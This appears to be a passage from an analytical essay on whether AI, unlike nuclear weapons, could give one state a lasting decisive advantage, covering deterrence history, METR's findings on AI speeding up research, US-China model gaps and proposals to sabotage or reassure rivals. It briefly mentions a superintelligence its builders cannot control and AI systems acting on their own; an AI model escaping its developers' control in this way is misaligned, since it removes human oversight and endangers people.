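On this theory, conquering a nuclear power is irrational, because the closer the invader comes to winning, the more likely it is to suffer retaliation. Russia's experience after the Soviet collapse fits this theory. Its economy shrank by about 40 per cent in the 1990s, and the United States had a greater lead over other states than any country in modern history. Yet Craig and Amadae point out that the United States could not safely invade or even seriously coerce Russia or China, because both could still retaliate. Nuclear weapons limited what a stronger state could do with its advantage,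 although they did not keep Russia near the top of the ranking or restore Britain and France to it.

### Why the competition continued

If a small, secure arsenal is enough, each superpower should have stopped after building one, but by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Even after deep cuts, the United States had about 3,700 in its stockpile in February 2026, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

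The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think that states had good reason to keep competing, because no arsenal is secure for ever. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that better technology is making it easier to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief based on their article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

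That improvement matters a great deal when an attacker has to destroy every silo. The table shows the results of applying those two figures to a force of 200 silos, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance per warhead | Warheads per silo | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2 | 166 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

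The attack changes from a gamble to a plausible plan mostly because of the third warhead aimed at each target. Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that planners used to assign at most two warheads to each target, because the first explosions could destroy the warheads that followed. Greater accuracy has reduced this problem. But the table's results also depend on the defender leaving its missiles in their silos, when it could launch them as soon as it detected the attack.

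Submarines are harder to find than silos, but they have not always been safe either. According to *International Security*, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Soviet retaliation was therefore less certain than the theory assumed.

Lieber and Press are among several recent critics of the theory. Paul Avey's *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books by these critics, notes that they all accept that nuclear weapons make major war less likely between states that have them. But they dispute the claim that these states can therefore relax. For instance, a small arsenal might deter an attack in peacetime but become the enemy's first target once a conventional war starts.

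Craig and Amadae reply that the critics treat military planners and political leaders as if they were the same people. American officers drew up plans to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but when war looked possible over Berlin and Cuba, American presidents made concessions to avoid it, despite having far more weapons than the Soviet Union. The arms race lasted for decades, but that does not prove it was wise. The United States also refused to recognise Communist China for thirty years, a policy most historians now consider a mistake.

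This reply is convincing about war but less so about everything else. If presidents with a large advantage still backed away from fighting, the fear of retaliation did not depend on a perfectly secure Soviet force. But governments also spent enormous sums on gaining an advantage or denying one to their rival, and under Jervis's theory they had little reason to. War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* similarly concludes that the theory fails to explain American grand strategy but explains wartime strategy better.

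### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons. If sole possession of a powerful technology brings dominance, the country should have got most of what it wanted in this period.

The United States had fewer bombs than most people supposed. According to figures the government later declassified, there were 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military did not keep them assembled, and a team of about 40 needed two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

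American diplomats hoped that the bomb would help them anyway. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to London to negotiate over the peace treaties and the new Soviet-backed governments in Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Communists later took full control of both countries, and of Czechoslovakia in 1948. Iran looks like a success, since Soviet troops left the country's north in May 1946 under American pressure. President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

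The United States also tried to use its monopoly to secure a permanent settlement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American superiority. Waltz later wrote that it was surprising that Americans had expected the plan to dissuade the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but not that it built one.

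The Berlin blockade was the most serious test of the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but these planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly had not prevented the blockade, though it may help explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes.

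The United States kept its existing position in Berlin but failed to change the situation in Eastern Europe. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found the same pattern in later decades. *Just Like Yesterday?* summarises their work as showing that nuclear weapons help a state deter challenges but do not help it compel others to give something up, largely because defenders care more about what they stand to lose. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) object that this debate takes too little account of selection. States choose which threats to make and which to defy, so recorded threats are not a fair sample. For example, if a rival gives way before anyone threatens it, there may be no threat to record.

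The military option was also less attractive than the word "monopoly" suggests. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It expected that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

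The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Brodie had written in 1946 that the American monopoly was "bound to be short-lived", but the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Spies had given Soviet scientists a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, which they copied closely. They still needed four years, mostly because they had to find uranium and build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium.

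One case with so few bombs cannot prove that a monopoly never brings dominance. A more ruthless government with a few hundred bombs might have tried to stop the Soviet programme by force, as some prominent Americans wanted to do. But the case does count against the idea that dominance follows automatically. In late 1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and China had none, yet China sent its army to fight American troops in Korea.

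### How AI differs from the bomb

Officials and researchers often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and the comparison holds for some features much better than for others.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of having more | Small once enough would survive an attack | No known limit |
| Visibility of tests | Radioactive debris and shock waves travel far | Developers can test in private |
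| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Civilian use | Mainly power and medicine | Most kinds of work |
| Copying | A stolen design is useless without the material | A stolen model works on suitable computers |

Two nuclear rivals reach a stalemate because each can punish the other no matter how many weapons the other has. AI does not produce such a stalemate by itself, and this difference matters most for the balance of power. If two states both have capable AI, the one with more or better AI may still have an advantage, as with factories or aircraft.

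Whether a state has reason to attack a rival's AI programme depends partly on whether AI's effects arrive gradually or suddenly. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers a state that is permanently behind and must decide whether to attack or wait. Suppose an attack would lead to a war that does the state 50 units of harm. If the rival's gradual progress would do it 10 units of harm, it should wait. If a sudden breakthrough would do it 80, it has a reason to attack first. The bomb was clearly a sudden change, since a device either explodes or it does not. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI's effects will be gradual or sudden, and add a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things such as hacking.

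Even smooth improvement in AI can cross a threshold. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where one side may set a trap that becomes apparent only several moves later. If the trap closes at the tenth move, a system that looks eight moves ahead will fall into it, but will avoid it once it has improved enough to look twelve ahead.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect than advances in AI, which makes AI rivalry harder to manage. In September 1949, days after the first Soviet test, an American aircraft picked up radioactive particles over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the finding later that month. An AI breakthrough inside a data centre might leave nothing for outsiders to detect. A government could then be years behind without knowing it, or launch a costly programme to catch up with a breakthrough that never happened.

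Ownership also differs. American law made the material for bombs government property in 1946, whereas companies now pay for most frontier AI. Pruet and colleagues put American military research and development at about $140 billion in 2025 and estimate that the largest US cloud companies were spending several hundred billion dollars that year on AI infrastructure. A government can therefore draw on a research effort as large as its own, but it does not direct that effort.

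*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works mostly defend the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter strategically and could cause vast harm. They tend to reject the claim that AI competition as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

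Several of these writers compare chips to uranium, since both are physical, hard to make and essential. Hatz reports two limits to this comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and nothing in nuclear history resembles the publication of a trained model. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design but not the plutonium it required. Someone who steals a trained model can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

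Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some authors have used to propose that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It also offers warnings. The Baruch Plan suggests that a leading state's rivals will reject any agreement that preserves its lead, and Soviet spying suggests that secrecy will not protect a lead for long. Both warnings are sensible and do not depend on AI resembling a bomb. However, Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so researchers who consider the comparison a waste of time were unlikely to be included.

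### Could AI make nuclear forces easier to find?

AI could change the nuclear balance without resembling nuclear weapons. If it helped one state find and destroy another's missiles and submarines, it could remove the protection that second-strike capability gives weaker powers, whose other disadvantages would then matter again.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Columbia class, twelve American submarines that will carry nuclear missiles. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, ten years of research would have produced a century of progress at the old rate, bringing the technology to the level planners had expected in 2130. A submarine first deployed around 2040 would retire around 2082, after its planned 42 years of service. On its first patrol, it would face sensors that planners had not expected until about 50 years after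 its retirement.

The illustration is hypothetical and assumes that AI speeds up only submarine detection. The same AI might also help engineers build quieter submarines or better decoys. The outcome also depends on how much a century of progress in sensors would extend the range at which they can detect a submarine.

Magnetic detection shows why this is difficult. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine at twice the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. Suppose that a sensor can detect a submarine 1 kilometre away, and that the submarine has been moving at 5 knots for a day since anyone last located it. It could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 222 kilometres, or about 155,000 square kilometres. Watching all of that at once would take

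222² / 1² ≈ 49,000 sensors.

If the sensors were ten times as sensitive, they could detect a submarine only about 2.15 times as far away, and the searcher would still need more than 10,000 of them. If sensitivity doubled every decade, it would improve about a thousandfold in a century, extending the range to 10 kilometres. About 490 sensors would then be enough to find a submarine that had been located a day earlier, but searching 10 million square kilometres of ocean for one that nobody had located would take about 32,000.

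This calculation favours the searcher, because waves, rocks on the seabed and solar activity also disturb the magnetic field. Beyond some point, a more sensitive instrument only picks up more of this noise. AI could help by separating a submarine's signal from the noise and by combining magnetic readings with sound and other data. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors easier to use at sea, though in February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Quantum sensors are another candidate, and Press writes that even sceptics expect fairly mature systems in roughly a decade.

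Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were vulnerable. The Cold War record is not such a reason, because it shows American success against Soviet submarines, many of which were noisy. China and Russia have more reason than the United States to worry about their submarines.

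AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes the mobile missiles that China and Russia carry on large trucks as easy to destroy but extremely difficult to locate for long enough to hit. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres covers about 1/44 of that area, so the attacker would need about 44 warheads. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would reduce that number to about 5, and one might be enough if the missile could receive new coordinates in flight.

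AI is likely to help more in the search for mobile missiles on land than in the search at sea, because much of the delay on land comes from sorting through images and radar data. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. American forces now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and software that can search the data they collect. But Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could also make the defender's deception more effective, for instance by working out which decoys will fool an enemy's software.

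An attacker also has to succeed against all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, far better than anyone can do today, its chance of destroying all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least one submarine would survive, probably with more than the eight warheads that Macmillan thought would finish Britain. Missile defences might stop some of the warheads, and a cyberattack might prevent the order to fire, but the attacker could not rehearse either against the real enemy. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk.

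Press argues that even if AI also helps states hide their nuclear weapons, commanders will be less confident that those weapons would survive an attack. According to an article in International Security, the strongest nuclear powers are likely to keep their arsenals safe, while weaker ones struggle to do so. China kept a small force for decades, but in 2022 the Pentagon estimated that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. A government that cannot afford such an expansion could instead plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to discover a false alarm.

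## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

Only a state with an extraordinary technological lead could hope to find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces. Some writers think AI could give one state such a lead permanently. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Britain's industrial lead, by contrast, lasted for decades and then passed to the United States.

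### The argument in three premises

The argument for expecting such an advantage has three premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows.
2. A large lead in AI yields military and economic superiority.
3. The leader can use that superiority before its rivals respond.

If all three are true, the leader could shut down every other AI programme by threats or force, and nobody would be left to overtake it.

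The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument well known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared the usual gap between rival projects with the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, the point at which it surpasses humans in nearly all fields. The gap between rivals is often short: the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device nine months after the United States, and the first American satellite followed Sputnik by less than four months. If the jump to superintelligence took days, the leading project would probably finish before any other had begun. If it took decades, several projects would be under way at once. If it took months, either could happen.

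Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could match human researchers by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies of it, which might make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year. He thought a lead of a few months over China could then be decisive, even against nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They accept that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm the others, much as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they expect rivals to foresee this and attack the leader's AI projects first.

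Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) point out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that the argument also assumes the builders of a superintelligence can control it. If they can't, the AI serves no state, so none gains the advantage. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the winning state would remain stable at home.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every d months and the leader is t months ahead. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's, is then

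2^(t/d)

A 12-month lead makes the leader 2^(12/6) = 4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, and 2^(12/3) = 16 times as capable if it doubles every three.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 6 months | Capability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 4 | 16 |

The most widely used measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR first found that this length doubled every seven months, but among recent models it doubled about every three and a half. With a 12-month lead, a developer's models could complete tasks 3.3 times as long as its rival's models could at the old pace, and 10.8 times as long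 at the new one.

A large lead in AI capability can, however, produce a much smaller lead in power. For example, a missile programme might take ten years, with two for design and eight for testing and production. An AI that made design four times as fast would shorten the programme to 8.5 years. One that made design sixteen times as fast would shorten it to about 8.1 years, so the state with the far better AI would get its missile less than five months earlier.

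A small difference in capability can produce a large difference in results. In the British and American test of July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step intrusion in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If every step were equally hard, the success rate per step would be about 93 per cent for Kimi K3 and nearly 99 per cent for the best closed models. The effect of a lead therefore depends on the task, and no single ratio can measure how much stronger it makes a state.

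### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the first premise comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

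The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The published case relies heavily on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to check, so the index may overstate improvement on other tasks.

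Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect: they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these informal polls very little weight. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that such a figure could be consistent with overall progress only doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

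Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through better methods as well as more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of past progress. If the contribution from compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments keeps growing as before, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much work from researchers. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest discoveries come first.

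By the same arithmetic, reaching four times the original pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast (0.5 + 7 × 0.5 = 4) and researchers to do 49 times as much work (7² = 49). A company could run many copies of an AI model to do that work, but the copies would compete with experiments for chips. However, METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about these limits several times during the study.

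Humans also still do the essential work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Bostrom's scenario of a jump within days would probably require AI that can make such contributions.

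METR's study shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but whether this makes a lead grow depends on what rivals do. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both improve at the same pace. If only the leader then doubles its pace, after a year it will have made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower 12, so the gap will have grown from 6 months of progress to 18. If both double their pace, the gap stays at 6 months of progress at the old rate, which the follower can now make in three months.

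METR had inside access to only one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR said that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Neither explanation shows whether Chinese developers are accelerating at the same rate.

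### The gap between American and Chinese models

In a 2023 pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. Those rounds have only just begun, but the leaders were still within reach in 2026. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

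Estimates of the gap vary with the test and the month. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data to estimate that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. Mozilla also calculated that the capability of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

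But the trends soon changed. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that American restrictions on chips and copying could widen the gap to as much as nine months. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, though part of that difference came from a new scoring method that disadvantaged Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap in cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model on Epoch's index, the Chinese GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

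Bloomberg Intelligence reached a very different conclusion in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It found that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A percentage difference is a poor measure of a lead when both scores are high, because neither model has much room to improve its score. DeepSeek's model missed about 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's, and the benchmark does not show how many months it would need to close that gap.

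The estimates in months are more useful and range from about four to nine. If capability doubles every three and a half months, the leader is between 2.2 and 5.9 times as capable. The true American lead may be larger, because these tests cover only publicly available models. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time METR reported, but Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

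### Copying and theft

A follower can close part of the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. Distillation works only on models that the follower can query, so a company could protect its lead by not releasing its best model, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

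Spies can steal AI technology before a company releases it. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a trained model and judged that no AI company could yet protect its models from a determined effort by the most capable states.

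If a rival stole every new model six months after it was trained, the leader could never be more than six months ahead. But the value of those six months would depend on the pace of progress. If capability doubled every six months, the leader would be twice as capable as the thief, but if it doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as capable.

Anyone who steals a model also needs enough chips to run it. Kimi K3 is free to download, but the file is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's report lists a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running it. According to the report, most people who have such a model cannot run it.

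This evidence only partly supports the first premise. AI is speeding up research, and the American lead probably grew in the autumn of 2026. But restrictions on chips and copying may explain much of that growth, and the gap had been narrowing only a few months earlier. A self-reinforcing lead should widen steadily as AI does more of the research, so a few more years of measurements would test the premise much better.

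### From better AI to superior force

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead brings military dominance is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition lost about 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead. But Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes made that technology far more effective, and China's army might not repeat them.

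Even if technology explained the whole result, a few months' lead would not be enough to repeat it. If AI made military research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. To get 20 or 30 years ahead, a state would need a lead of two or three years at that speed, or a six-month lead with research at 40 to 60 times the ordinary speed.

Economic superiority would also take time. Aschenbrenner suggests that AI and robots could raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year or more. If two economies started equal and one grew at 30 per cent a year while the other grew at 3, the first would be about twice as large after three years and about ten times as large after ten. That would be the fastest change in the balance of power in modern history, but the slower-growing state would have years to notice and react. It would have even more time if firms and armed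 forces were slow to adopt the technology.

*AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, describes five problems that could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate or a "fog-of-war machine" that makes all information about the battlefield untrustworthy. The others are a broader shift in power between states, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and instability while states compete to build AGI. Mitre and Predd consider wonder weapons possible but advise the US government not to stake its strategy on any single outcome.

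A later RAND study by Zachary Burdette and colleagues divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Better AI could help both sides in each contest. A state might therefore gain a large advantage in cyber attack but a very small one in finding submarines.

In a study for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials. None was confident that they could predict AI's effects, but many thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut. A lead in AI would probably make a state stronger, but how much stronger would depend on its institutions, which the lead would not automatically improve.

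### Using the advantage in time

The third premise is the weakest. A weapon that takes eight years to test and produce gives no protection against a rival whose AI is nine months behind, because the rival can design its own version long before the leader's enters service. The leader could win the race only if AI and robots greatly shortened production as well as design.

Cyber weapons avoid this problem because they need no factory. A state could use a newly discovered flaw the same day, and the defender might lack a comparable model to find and fix it first. But a cyberattack that disabled a country's power grid would leave its missile submarines at sea. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept.

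The leader would also have to want to use its advantage. The United States never attacked the Soviet nuclear programme while the Americans were the only ones with nuclear weapons. An American president might also not learn of a breakthrough inside a private company until weeks of the time available to act had passed.

An AI that improved itself dramatically within days or weeks could overcome several of these obstacles, as Bostrom argued. METR's findings don't rule that out, but a doubled pace of research falls far short of it. A decisive strategic advantage therefore seems unlikely while leads last months and armed forces take years to change. Governments might still act on a small chance of such an advantage, because the consequences for the states left behind would be so severe.

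### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals can prevent a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that feared a rival's project could start by spying on it, then covertly interfere with training. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since any state could expect this response, none would have reason to try for dominance.

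They believe the great powers are already close to this situation because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

To deter a state, a threat of sabotage needs to be much more reliable than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Suppose the leading state thinks its rivals have a 60 per cent chance of detecting its project in time and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. It would then put the overall chance of being stopped at 30 per cent. A 30 per cent chance of losing some data centres might not deter it if the prize were lasting supremacy, but the same chance of nuclear retaliation would deter almost any government, because it could lose its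 cities.

Saboteurs can try more than once, however. If each of five independent attempts had a 30 per cent chance of success, the project's chance of surviving them all would be 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. Deterrence could therefore work against a project that took years. It would be least reliable against a very fast project, which rivals would fear most.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected in 2025 that rivals would struggle to tell when a project had become dangerous and could not count on stopping it. In its study, METR could not determine whether progress had sped up by 1.3 times or 3 times, even after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information.

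Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require precise knowledge, and that AI companies employ too many people to keep a major breakthrough secret. Nuclear deterrence also worked without exact agreement on what would start a war. But when a government threatens to strike before the other side has done anything, uncertainty might lead it to bomb a data centre that was training a customer-service model, or to wait for clearer evidence until it was too late.

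Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly developed, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to put more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that a delay is useful if states spend the time negotiating. But open attacks on data centres would make negotiating harder, and bombing them on another great power's territory could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

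### Showing restraint

Rivals have less reason to attack if they believe the leading country would leave them alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals of that. They use "trampling" for a leading country's use of a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would decide not to trample rivals even if it could, and would make that decision believable in advance.

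Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the same kind of promise. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted limits on AI. China would then have to trust a country that was about to become strong enough to ignore the agreement.

Patell and Guest call this difficulty the power shift problem. A promise has to hold after AI has changed what the United States can gain by breaking it. Suppose Washington deposited $100 billion abroad and agreed to lose the money if it attacked. If AI then made the American economy ten times as big, the loss would hurt only about a tenth as much. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. A new president may not share the last one's restraint, and a sitting president may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible.

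Scholars of international relations distinguish four kinds of costly signal, by which a state shows that it means what it says:

- **Tying hands:** the state pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays at the start, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs:** it commits itself to continuing payments.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays at the start but can recover some of the cost by keeping its word.

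Sunk costs are unlikely to reassure anyone, because an aggressive state would also accept them if it expected to dominate the world later. Tying hands is more promising in principle, since it changes what the state gains by breaking its word. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, which they could not do if the United States already dominated them.

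The alternative is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour, and using hardware to block certain AI capabilities. A rival would need a way to check that the United States was not secretly running a different model. The Pentagon's objection to a model that might refuse to cooperate would also give the rival reason to doubt that Washington wanted such limits.

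Patell and Guest acknowledge that full reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But governments are unlikely to be sure. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. It sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then trample others. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. If signals of restraint cut the last figure to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to 18 per cent and the rival holds back. A rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage would attack unless the last figure fell to 20 per cent or below.

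This makes restraint worth trying even if the signals are imperfect. The United States made similar choices in the Cold War, sometimes designing its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning a war. Private ownership of AI does not remove the need for reassurance. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, an Alphabet company, as an extension of American state power.

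Restraint is hard to combine with using a lead to buy time for safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, but argued that democracies could slow only by as much as their lead over China allowed, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Without one, the Chinese government cannot tell whether the United States is widening its lead to slow down safely or to dominate. An agreed limit on the lead might help, but each country would have to let the other measure its progress in AI.

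## How control of scarce inputs becomes leverage

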